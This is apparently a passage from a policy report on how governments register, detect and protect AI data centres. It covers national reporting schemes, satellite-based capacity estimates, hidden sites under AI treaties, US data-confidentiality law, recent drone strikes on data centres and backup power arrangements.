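Whether a data centre is on Australia's register depends on who its customers are. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended, a commercial data storage or processing site counts as critical if its operator knows it serves mainly government bodies. It also counts if it mainly handles important business data for the operators of other critical infrastructure, such as a power company or a hospital. The Act sets no threshold in megawatts or floor area.

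The company responsible for a site must report the site's location, the area it serves, who operates it and the arrangements for running it. Anyone with a direct interest of at least 10 per cent in the site must report their ownership and any influence they have over it. The Act requires more information about ownership than the European energy database collects, because it grew partly out of concern about foreign control of ports and power networks. Companies must report most changes within 30 days, so the register should be more current than an annual survey.

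The Department of Home Affairs keeps the register and is not allowed to publish it, but the Act lets the department share the contents for specified purposes. Separately, the Act lets ministers direct operators in some circumstances.

The customer test could exclude an important AI site. If a developer rented an entire 200 MW campus near Sydney to train a model, and the campus had no government or infrastructure customers, it would not qualify automatically on a plain reading of the test, although a much smaller hall that stored tax records would. The minister can declare an individual asset critical, but someone would first have to tell the minister about the campus.

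Australia's National Greenhouse and Energy Reporting Act 2007 requires corporations to report any facility that uses at least 100 terajoules of energy a year, equal to a constant demand of about 3.2 MW. A 200 MW data centre campus would use many times that much. The reports go to the Clean Energy Regulator, which does not focus on AI and mostly publishes totals for whole companies. They show how much electricity and fuel a facility used, but not what its computers were doing.

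Australia is also working on legislation specifically for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. Singapore passed such a law in October 2026. It requires a licence for data centres that need at least 10 MW of electrical capacity or earn at least S$100 million a year from local users. About two-thirds of the country's 70 sites are covered. A licence gives the authorities more than a register does, because an operator has a strong commercial reason not to open without a licence.

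### China's plans and energy meters

China's government tries to decide where computing capacity should go, so it learns about many data centres before they are built. In 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters under the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which steers suitable work towards western provinces with more land and cheaper energy. A 2023 action plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other bodies set a target of 300 exaflops of national computing power by 2025 (an exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second).

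MIIT publishes national totals against these plans. In mid-2025 it counted 10.85 million standard racks in use. A standard rack is an accounting unit of 2.5 kW, so the total is about 27 gigawatts for all data centres, not only those used for AI. The ministry needs figures from lower levels to produce this total, but the total does not show how complete those figures are or whether officials check them.

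Chinese energy officials receive information about individual projects. Under rules issued in 2023, a construction project needs its own energy review unless it will use less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and less than 1,000 tonnes of standard coal in total energy, the unit China uses to add up different fuels. The electricity limit equals a constant demand of about 0.6 MW, so a developer could hardly build a large AI data centre lawfully without telling a government office how much energy it expects to use.

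Once a site is running, China's Energy Conservation Law requires a yearly report from any organisation that uses energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year. That threshold equals about 9 MW of constant demand if officials count electricity at its heat value, or under 4 MW if they count the fuel burned to generate it. The authorities can also impose the same duties on organisations that use half as much. The government has been connecting these large users to an online monitoring system, which in principle would give officials much more recent figures than a yearly report.

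China regulates the security of critical information infrastructure separately. Under its 2021 regulations, the ministry in charge of each sector decides which systems are critical, without waiting for operators to register, and notifies the operators and the Ministry of Public Security. The lists are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many AI data centres are on them.

In May 2025 China's industry ministry, MIIT, announced a plan to connect the country's public computing resources by 2028. The plan calls for common standards and an identifier for each resource, so that a customer in one province could find and use spare chips in another. Its purpose is commercial, but the state could also learn more about the country's computing capacity, because a working system would show its managers what capacity is currently on offer. It would show them less about machines that companies keep for their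 own models.

The Cyberspace Administration of China separately requires many providers of public generative AI services to file details of their algorithms. China therefore has records of both models and buildings, but its published rules do not show that anyone routinely matches them.

### The records compared

The table covers the main reporting schemes. It leaves out China's list of critical infrastructure, to which operators do not report.

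| Scheme | Purpose | Who reports, and from what size | What it records | Who can read it | Backup power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy database (in force) | Energy | Site operators, from 500 kW of installed IT power | Owner, municipality, IT power, energy and water use | The Commission; each state for its own sites | Redundancy, and electricity from generators |
| EU NIS2 registry (in force) | Security | Data-centre companies with 50 staff, or over €10 million in turnover and assets | Addresses, contacts, internet ranges | National authorities; ENISA for most of it | No |
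| UK Bill (proposed) | Security | Operators, from 1 MW of rated IT load, or 10 MW for enterprise sites | Names, addresses and contacts at first | Ofcom | Only if Ofcom asks |
| Australian critical infrastructure register (in force) | Security | Responsible companies and direct owners; depends on customers, not size | Location, operators, ownership | Home Affairs, which may share it | No |
| Australian energy reports (in force) | Energy | Corporations, from 100 terajoules a year at a facility | Energy use by fuel, emissions | Clean Energy Regulator | Fuel burned |
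| Chinese energy reports (in force) | Energy | Organisations, from 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year | Energy use and efficiency | Energy-conservation departments | Fuel burned, within total energy use |

The European database would be the most useful one for an official looking for AI sites, because it has a low reporting threshold and records installed IT power. If the official knows that a site is used for AI, that figure can be used to estimate roughly how many chips it has. However, the database does not show which sites are used for AI. It classifies them only as enterprise, colocation or co-hosting (where the operator supplies the machines as well as the building).

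### What they record about backup power

The EU's energy database is the only one of these schemes with a standard entry for backup equipment. Operators report their redundancy, which engineers write as N, N+1 or 2N. N is the equipment a site needs to run normally, N+1 adds one spare unit, and 2N duplicates everything. The entry shows whether a site could survive the failure of a component, but gives little indication of how long it could run on backup power, because an operator would report 2N even if the site's fuel tanks were nearly empty.

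Operators also report how much electricity their backup generators produced during the year. A 20 MW site that tests its generators at half load for an hour every month would report 120 megawatt-hours. So would an identical site that ran no tests but lost its grid supply for six hours and ran its generators at full load throughout. Neither figure would show how much longer the generators could have kept running.

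The entry for batteries covers only the capacity that a data centre offered to the grid, as a yearly average in kilowatts. A site that kept all its batteries for its own emergencies could correctly report zero.

European pollution law provides more information about the generators. Under a 2015 directive on medium-sized combustion plants, each member state keeps a public register of engines, turbines and boilers with a heat input between 1 and 50 MW. Member states are adding older plants in stages until 2029. Each entry lists the plant's type, fuel, address and expected hours of use. Britain adopted similar rules before it left the EU.

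A diesel engine turns roughly 40 per cent of its fuel's heat into electricity, so a 3 MW backup generator has a heat input of about 7.5 MW and belongs on the register. If an official found forty of them at one address, the site would have about 120 MW of backup generation, enough to power a 100 MW facility. The official would still have to ask the operator how much diesel was stored there.

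## Can a data centre be found without its owner's help?

An outside observer can find most large AI data centres from public records and satellite images, and can usually estimate their power to within a factor of about 1.4. Small sites are much harder to find. Epoch AI, which has no legal power to question owners, estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest may be missing from the database without being hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach roughly 100 MW of IT load. Most of the sites it tracks are in the United States.

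### Permits, connection requests and chip sales

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a news report, a company announcement or a social media post, and then looks for permits. In the United States a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, because its diesel generators pollute when they run. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Adding up the generators' capacities gives a rough figure for the site's peak demand, as with Europe's registers of combustion plants. But the largest AI sites increasingly install too few generators to power the whole site, so the sum can be far too low. A permit also describes a plan, which the company may later change. Some local governments don't publish their permits online, and a site there would escape this kind of search.

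A request for a grid connection shows how much power a developer wants, and where, before anybody clears the land, but outsiders can rarely see these requests. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that data centres have no downloadable public queue like the one for power stations, and that developers hide behind holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. When requests become public, the main source of error is duplicate requests for the same project. Developers don't need to file a request for a site that never connects to the grid.

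Chip sales show how much computing power exists and who bought it, but not where it is. Very few companies make the parts of an advanced AI chip, so the total is fairly well known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even at the H100's 1.8 kilowatts each, a million chips in one place would draw 1.8 gigawatts, more than any working campus does. A hidden stock of that size would therefore have to be spread over many sites.

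Resale, smuggling and rental all make these records less reliable. A buyer in one country can rent its chips to a customer in another without moving them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how China uses computing power, the US government would need something like a know-your-customer rule, which requires sellers to check who their customers are.

### What satellites show

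Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten metres, can show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

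Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon data centres in images of Madison County, Mississippi, but they had already read that the company had some there. They searched the county for the site, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), says an analyst with no idea where to look probably could not reliably pick out even very large sites, because the buildings can look too generic. Scher and Thiergart (2025) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

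Images are better for following construction. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and FAS judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an official who relied on the press release would have misjudged the progress by months.

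Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how far this works in a country that publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* judges that a building is running when satellite images show coloured smears on its cooling-tower fans. The smears appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment while the fans are turning. Water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside are further evidence. For one building, Epoch AI took the completion date from a local government announcement and allowed three months for fitting the servers. It estimates that the campus has 170 MW of IT load and the computing power of 81,000 H100s. It lowered these estimates on 6 November from 184 MW and 89,000, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

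Ordinary images show only the outside of a building, which is their main weakness. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external fans. In China, substations are often indoors. A data centre could also go unnoticed in part of an older industrial plant that already had heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

Thermal images record surface temperature, so they can help show whether a finished building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre might stand out because it stays within a narrow temperature range all day. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu promises clients that they will see when a site goes live, whatever the weather, but this is a sales claim, and thick cloud blocks infrared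 light. FAS still lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. Heat from other industrial plant nearby would confuse the reading, and a site that released its heat into a river or the sea would look cooler.

### From cooling towers to chips

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, uses a unit's type, size and fans to estimate how much heat it can remove. For these seven towers, the estimate is 210.5 MW in total, or about 30 MW each.

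A permit for the site gives a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies about 212 MW. This differs from the earlier figure by less than 1 per cent.

The next step is to get from heat to IT load:

IT load = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The towers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so the overhead is more than 1, but less than Epoch AI's assumed peak PUE of 1.2. An overhead of 1.1 gives an IT load of about 191 MW. The building could then hold about 91,000 Nvidia B200s, each of which accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of IT load.

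Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT load to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this building the range is 137 to 268 MW, or 65,000 to 128,000 chips.

That range assumes the observer knows which chips are inside, and Google mostly uses its own. When a company does not disclose its chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the company was buying about three months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, about 840 per megawatt, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, about 2,300 per megawatt. An observer who measured the power perfectly but got the chip generation wrong could misjudge the computing power by a factor of almost three.

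### How well the estimates have held up

Epoch AI has had few chances to test its cooling model. In the two cases where it obtained a site's actual cooling capacity, the model's estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference value, such as an IT load calculated from a known number of chips, the estimates ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of that value. Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so these results probably overstate its accuracy. Product specifications suggest that the error could be as much as a factor of two in either direction, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment.

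The worst known mistake came from misidentifying the cooling equipment. Epoch AI first took the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistically high for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size.

FAS reports that Epoch AI's estimates for xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. FAS also estimated the site's capacity from its substations. The local utility had labelled one as 150 MW, and a newer one looked about the same size, so FAS inferred that it added another 150 MW. This matched the additional 150 MW that the utility had announced it would supply, though the first substation was carrying 142 MW. The match is a fairly weak test of the method, because the announcement came months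 before the image that FAS used.

These errors make any ranking of the largest sites uncertain. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the successor to the Memphis site, first at about 946 MW of IT load. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the Amazon campus at New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW, with Colossus 2 still at 946 and the Stargate campus at Abilene at 824. An error of a factor of 1.4 either way would put New Carlisle between about 740 and 1,450 MW. Epoch AI notes that the figures for Colossus 2 are firmer than most because its owner disclosed the type and number of its chips. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own satellite-based estimates, places New Carlisle fourth in the race to 1 gigawatt.

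The order changes again when the sites are ranked by computing power. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has 818,000 H100-equivalents and Abilene has 1,019,000, although Abilene has about a fifth less electrical power. The ranking by computing power is more useful to an official who wants to know where a leading model could be trained, but it requires one more inference.

### Could a government hide a large site?

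Most owners of large data centres aren't trying to hide them. But countries that agreed to limit AI development would have to worry about hidden data centres, and researchers have begun to study how well the same methods would find them.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a training run on 100,000 H100s on the seabed, which would need 150 to 200 MW. Existing undersea cables could deliver that much power and seawater would cool the chips well, but repairs would be difficult. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians often have to unplug and clean connectors by hand, which they cannot do inside a sealed capsule. The project would also be far larger than anything tried so far. Microsoft's test capsule off Orkney drew 240 kW, so the training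 run would need more than 600 capsules like it.

Teague and colleagues think that satellites would probably not notice the heat from a working underwater data centre capsule except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better but might not identify the source of the noise. The best chance to detect one would come during construction, because few shipyards can build large pressure hulls and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. They conclude that a state would be more likely to build underground or inside a disguised industrial site, though they don't rule out the sea.

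Those alternatives have had less study. Scher and Thiergart point out that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, which they could use to look for data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose combining satellite and infrared images with the records of companies that supply data-centre equipment, then sending inspectors to suspect sites. Inspections can resolve doubts that images leave, but they require the host country's consent or an agreement that obliges it to admit inspectors.

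Koopmanschap and Barten judge that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They consider these judgements very uncertain, and they assess only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. Rodriguez and Cox give a more hopeful figure in a summary of Plan A, a proposed verification deal between the United States and China. They write that about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1 per cent would still be about 200,000 chips, of a total of 20.2 million.

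How much of this uncertainty a government should accept is a political question. War on the Rocks compares it to the nuclear test-ban talks, in which each side's inspection demands reflected how much doubt it would tolerate more than what seismologists had found. The resulting treaty left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive verification.

### Why small sites are harder

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, which they treat as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The limit is mostly due to cooling towers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW and are unusual on small buildings. In the US, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings. A 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres, so a cooling tower would make it stand out.

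| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that more effort, or an intelligence agency's better equipment, might find smaller sites.

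The detection limit is also safer to express in megawatts than in chips, because it depends on cooling. At Abilene's ratio of computing power to IT load, even 10 MW supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), one of those Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which are too small for any satellite to find.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding a data centre. A utility would notice a customer that drew 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. A data centre that drew 0.1 MW would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary businesses.

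Large training campuses are easier to find than the sites that run finished models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The fast links between them work best over short distances (the optical cables from racks to the first layer of switches reach about 50 metres), so developers put the chips, with their power and cooling, close together. A finished model needs far fewer chips to answer requests, so a developer can run copies in rented rooms in many cities, where the chips share a building's cooling and electricity meter with other tenants. Even an observer who found the building would not know that a particular model was running there. Training may also become harder to spot if methods that need less communication between chips let developers spread a run over several smaller sites.

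### Sites with their own power plants

An off-grid data centre has no connection request, utility meter or transmission line leading to the site, which are some of the best evidence that a data centre exists. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses, which would need several gigawatts, plan to build and run their own off-grid supply.

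A gas plant makes a data centre easier to find. Turbines have tall exhaust stacks and large air inlets, usually in neat rows, and they need an air-quality permit and a fuel supply. The hypothetical 500 MW off-grid campus, which would appear in no American power record in force, would be among the easier sites to find from above. A small off-grid site might be harder to spot, because a few generators beside a factory are unremarkable.

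Turbines can also reveal what a company has not declared. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines at its Memphis site. In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had the site photographed from an aeroplane, and the pictures showed 35 turbines. FAS calls this a clear violation. After public complaints xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

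## May agencies share what they know, and what are the risks of a map?

US agencies may share some of what they know about data centres, but they could not share individual answers to Form EIA-872, the national survey that EIA has proposed. EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which restricts them to statistical work. In an emergency, an official might know that EIA had a site's answers but have no legal way to read them. Other information that agencies can share with each other may still be kept from the public, partly because a detailed map of data centres could also serve as a list of targets.

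### Answers to a statistical survey

The purpose determines what an official may do with the answers. The U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, which contains the 2018 Act, defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups without identifying their members. Any other use of identifiable data is nonstatistical. This includes regulation, law enforcement and anything else that affects a particular respondent's rights, privileges or benefits. It also includes releasing an answer under the Freedom of Information Act.

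When an agency collects data solely for statistics and promises confidentiality, it may not disclose an identifiable answer for any other use unless the respondent gives informed consent. The head of the agency must also approve the disclosure, and no other law may prohibit it.

FERC therefore couldn't use the survey answers to find data centres that had failed to register with NERC, and a security agency couldn't search them for campuses that relied on a single substation. The Act makes no exception for emergencies. An official who used a site's answers to cut off its power would be acting against a particular respondent. Even using the answers to send diesel to a site that was running out would be a nonstatistical use, because the official would have to identify the site.

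An EIA employee who wilfully disclosed an answer could face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The offence covers disclosure to an agency that isn't entitled to the data, so it could apply to an employee who emailed a file to another government department.

The Act also bars anyone from using six sections of earlier energy laws to obtain identifiable answers in EIA's data for nonstatistical purposes. One of the six, section 407 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, normally lets FERC request information that the department holds.

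There are a few narrow exceptions. The U.S. Code allows EIA to give an answer to a law enforcement agency prosecuting somebody for submitting false statistics. Congress can still obtain data for statistical purposes, including overseeing EIA's statistical work. EIA also has a procedure for giving outside researchers controlled access to confidential records. A university economist might therefore be able to study answers that the duty officer at an emergency centre could not see.

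The restrictions would matter most for the hypothetical 500 MW off-grid campus, which appears in no other federal energy record. No official responsible for stopping or protecting the campus could use its survey answers. The published totals might not help either, because EIA cannot publish data in "identifiable form", which includes anything from which a reader could reasonably infer the respondent's identity. If a state had only one off-grid campus, EIA could not publish a separate total for off-grid sites there.

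Congress made these rules because it found that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and complete. A company that expected EIA to pass its answers to a regulator would have reason to understate its load or fight the survey, as cryptocurrency miners did in 2024.

EIA could still share some of the information in an emergency. It could ask each respondent in advance for consent to share a few facts with named emergency agencies. It could also collect those facts separately for nonstatistical use, provided it told respondents and the public beforehand. EIA is already more open about power plants and publishes most of their answers to Form 860 plant by plant. A separate form listing each site's address, 24-hour telephone number and sources of power would give emergency officials basic information without disclosing the rest of the survey.

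### Grid details and voluntary reports

Different rules protect information about the grid. Since 2015 the Federal Power Act has let FERC and the Secretary of Energy designate sensitive details as critical electric infrastructure information, or CEII. Federal and state agencies may not release CEII under public-records laws, but they can share it with each other and with grid companies. FERC can also give it to outsiders who show a need for it and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

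FERC's rules protect engineering details that could help someone plan an attack, but not information that gives only a facility's general location. They might cover the protection settings at a campus's substation, but would not cover the fact that the campus exists. It is less clear how far they cover equipment inside a data centre, because a data centre is a grid customer rather than part of the grid.

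Companies can also volunteer information to the Department of Homeland Security under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. If the department accepts it as protected, officials can use it to analyse threats, issue warnings and help a site recover. They can also share it with state and local governments. Officials may not use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, but they can use it to investigate or prosecute a crime. The Act does not restrict an agency that obtains the same facts independently.

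| Information | Regulatory enforcement | Security work | Emergency response | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Form EIA-872 (proposed) | No, without consent | No, without consent | No, without consent | Aggregate figures only |
| CEII | Yes, by an agency that lawfully holds it | Yes | Yes | No, except to approved requesters |
| Voluntary reports to Homeland Security | Not directly in civil lawsuits without consent | Yes | Yes | No |

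The voluntary reports would be the easiest of the three to use in an emergency, but they contain only what companies choose to submit.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Local officials may be the first in government to hear of a new data centre. A developer that needs land, water or a tax break may require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement before it reveals its plans. This protects the developer from competitors and from landowners who would raise their prices, but residents may not learn who is behind a project until it is well advanced.

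A private contract can't override a public-records law or a valid federal order. But many public-records laws exempt trade secrets, and an official unsure what the contract allows might consult a lawyer before answering another agency's questions. A delay of a few days would hardly matter for a planning study, but it could make the answer useless in an emergency.

Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on 29 October 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* that the bill would make companies disclose whether a facility's owners had signed non-disclosure agreements with public officials. Companies would also have to report ownership, energy and water use, and any supply costs that other utility customers might have to bear. EIA would publish information about existing and proposed sites.

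The bill would set a maximum fine of $1 million a day, about 75 times the current maximum for failing to file Form 861. It would also require EIA to publish much of what the agency now plans to keep secret. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Attacks on data centres

Drones attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, described this as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon said drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, so the evidence for this attack is unusually good.

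Cloud companies prepare for failures by dividing each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings, power supplies and cooling. If one zone fails, the others are meant to take over its work. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Several large banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption. But AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) describes the disruption as limited and local, unlike earlier software faults at Amazon that caused outages worldwide.

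Some of the losses look permanent. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to data that customers had kept only at two of the affected sites, according to Mint's *Decoded*. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that was still accessible.

Reports of attacks in Russia are harder to confirm. In October, drones reportedly hit what the internet company Yandex calls its largest data centre, in Sasovo, and a large fire broke out. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* says Yandex acknowledged an incident and power supply problems but did not mention drones. Outage monitors found no widespread failure of Yandex's main consumer services. The data centre shares its grounds with a factory whose machine tools are used in Russia's defence industry, so the intended target is uncertain.

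The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point then claimed, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fire Point* (2026), that its drones had hit a second Yandex site, in the Kaluga region, and completely disabled several modules. The company has an obvious interest in advertising its drones. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports another attack, in Vladimir.

Mint reports that the strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. The three sites also held Yandex supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace because it has trouble buying advanced chips.

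Ukraine lost a data centre too, when a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a site belonging to the telecommunications company Datagroup on 19 October, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). Datagroup said it could not restore operations there.

None of these reports suggests that the attackers relied on a government register or a public map. Yandex itself had described the Sasovo site, and in 2022 the regional governor said publicly that it held tens of thousands of servers. The Revolutionary Guard said it chose the target in Bahrain because Amazon ran work for the US military there. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. If that was the real reason, the attackers chose the building because of who used it, which a map of locations would not show.

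### The case for publishing

The strongest argument for publishing information about individual sites is that it would help residents check whether technology companies have kept their promises to pay their fair share of electricity costs. When a utility builds power stations and lines for a data centre, it can recover the cost from that customer or spread it over everybody's bills. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026) presents EIA's planned survey as necessary to hold the companies to their promises. Aggregate figures would show how fast demand was growing, but not whether a particular company had kept its promise.

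Grid planning needs more detailed data, but less of it has to be public, because only engineers need to know a site's disconnection settings. Better published figures would still help outside researchers. ARI complains that they have had to reconstruct data centres' electricity use from inadequate data.

Residents who want to support or oppose a project need to know its owner, its location and roughly how much power and water it will use. They need to know before the local council votes, so an annual survey of operating sites would come too late.

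### What secrecy can protect

Keeping its location secret does little to protect a large data centre. Epoch AI already publishes a list of the biggest sites, analysts sell satellite-based estimates, and the campaigner Erin Brockovich has launched a public map. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor, told AP that such buildings are hard to hide. They also can't be moved, and a government with its own satellites could find most of them regardless of what EIA publishes.

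Secrecy protects smaller sites better, because commercial databases are incomplete and small buildings are hard to find by satellite. A complete official list would put all their addresses in one place, and its power figures would be more reliable than a commercial map's estimates.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A competitor that knew a site's load could estimate how many chips it held, and hourly readings might show when a large training run had started. Annual figures reveal much less, particularly if they are published a year later. Companies also sometimes choose to disclose capacity themselves, as Oracle did for Abilene, so it would be hard to argue that a regulator publishing a similar figure would be dangerous.

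Details about what is inside a site's fence deserve much stronger protection. An attacker would have much less work to do with a file that showed which component the site could not run without, how much fuel it had, and which hospitals had no copy of their data elsewhere. A ministry would want the same file to fix those weaknesses before an attack. For example, a warning before the Gulf strikes might have persuaded some of Amazon's customers to keep copies of their data elsewhere.

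Knowing which developer uses which hall could also help a foreign intelligence service decide where to try to steal a model's weights. An official trying to stop a dangerous AI system would urgently need the same information, which commercial maps often lack for shared cloud sites.

A sensible compromise would be to publish the owner, general location and approximate capacity of large sites, and to give emergency agencies confidential access to contacts, tenants and power arrangements. Each extra copy of the confidential file would be another one a spy could steal, so agencies would have to limit who could open it and record each time someone did. They would also have to make sure that the officer on duty overnight had access.

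## What keeps a data centre running when the grid supply stops?

Batteries usually keep a data centre's servers running for the first few minutes after a grid failure, and diesel generators then take over for as long as their fuel lasts. Many large AI sites instead back up only part of their load or run their own gas plants, occasionally with no grid connection.

### The first minutes

When the grid voltage dips, a data centre's controls move the servers to stored energy at once, because nobody can know in the first few milliseconds whether the dip will last a twentieth of a second or two days. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review of the July 2024 event in Virginia, describes three designs of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). In a centralised design, each UPS has a bank of batteries and serves 2 to 5 MW, so a 100 MW load would need 20 to 50 of them.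 In a decentralised design, small units of 3 to 4 kW sit in the racks, and the same load would need at least 25,000. In a diesel rotary UPS, a spinning flywheel drives a generator while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

Some sites also have large outdoor batteries, which can exchange power with the grid as well as provide backup. Batteries inside racks mostly provide only backup, although newer designs that distribute direct current at up to 800 volts could let them support the grid too, according to Gerber (2026). The batteries' location matters to anyone trying to turn off a particular group of machines, because opening a breaker upstream of a rack leaves the batteries inside it connected.

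The diesel engines start within 10 to 30 seconds. Generators that share a load must first match each other's voltage and timing, and the controls then usually add the load in blocks so that the engines don't stall. Chillers often have no battery backup and must restart once the generators are running, which can take several minutes. A liquid-cooled rack that draws 100 kilowatts would overheat long before that if its coolant stopped moving, so designers have good reason to put the pumps on battery power even where the chillers have none.

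If the generators fail to start, the batteries leave little time to fix them. Supplying 100 MW for five minutes takes about 8.3 megawatt-hours of stored energy, while supplying it for 48 hours would take 4,800. A site with a spare generator can keep running if one fails. If several fail, the operator has to shut down some of the servers, preferably before the batteries run out.

When the grid voltage recovers, a battery UPS normally returns its load to the grid within moments, but a rotary system usually stays on its engine until someone transfers it back by hand. NERC found that some data centres have controls that count voltage dips. After three dips in one minute, these controls typically move the site to backup, where it stays until someone reconnects it manually. A disturbance of less than two minutes can therefore leave a site running on diesel for hours.

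### Fuel for two days

A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a diesel generator turns roughly 40 per cent of it into electricity. Each kilowatt-hour of electricity therefore takes about a quarter of a litre:

Fuel in litres = load in kilowatts × hours × 0.25

A facility with a 100 MW load would need 1.2 million litres of fuel (about 317,000 US gallons) to run for 48 hours. This figure is calculated from the fuel's heat content, not measured at a working site. Lightly loaded engines burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour, so actual consumption could easily be 10 per cent higher.

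| Load on the generators | Fuel per hour (litres) | Fuel for 12 hours (litres) | Fuel for 48 hours (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
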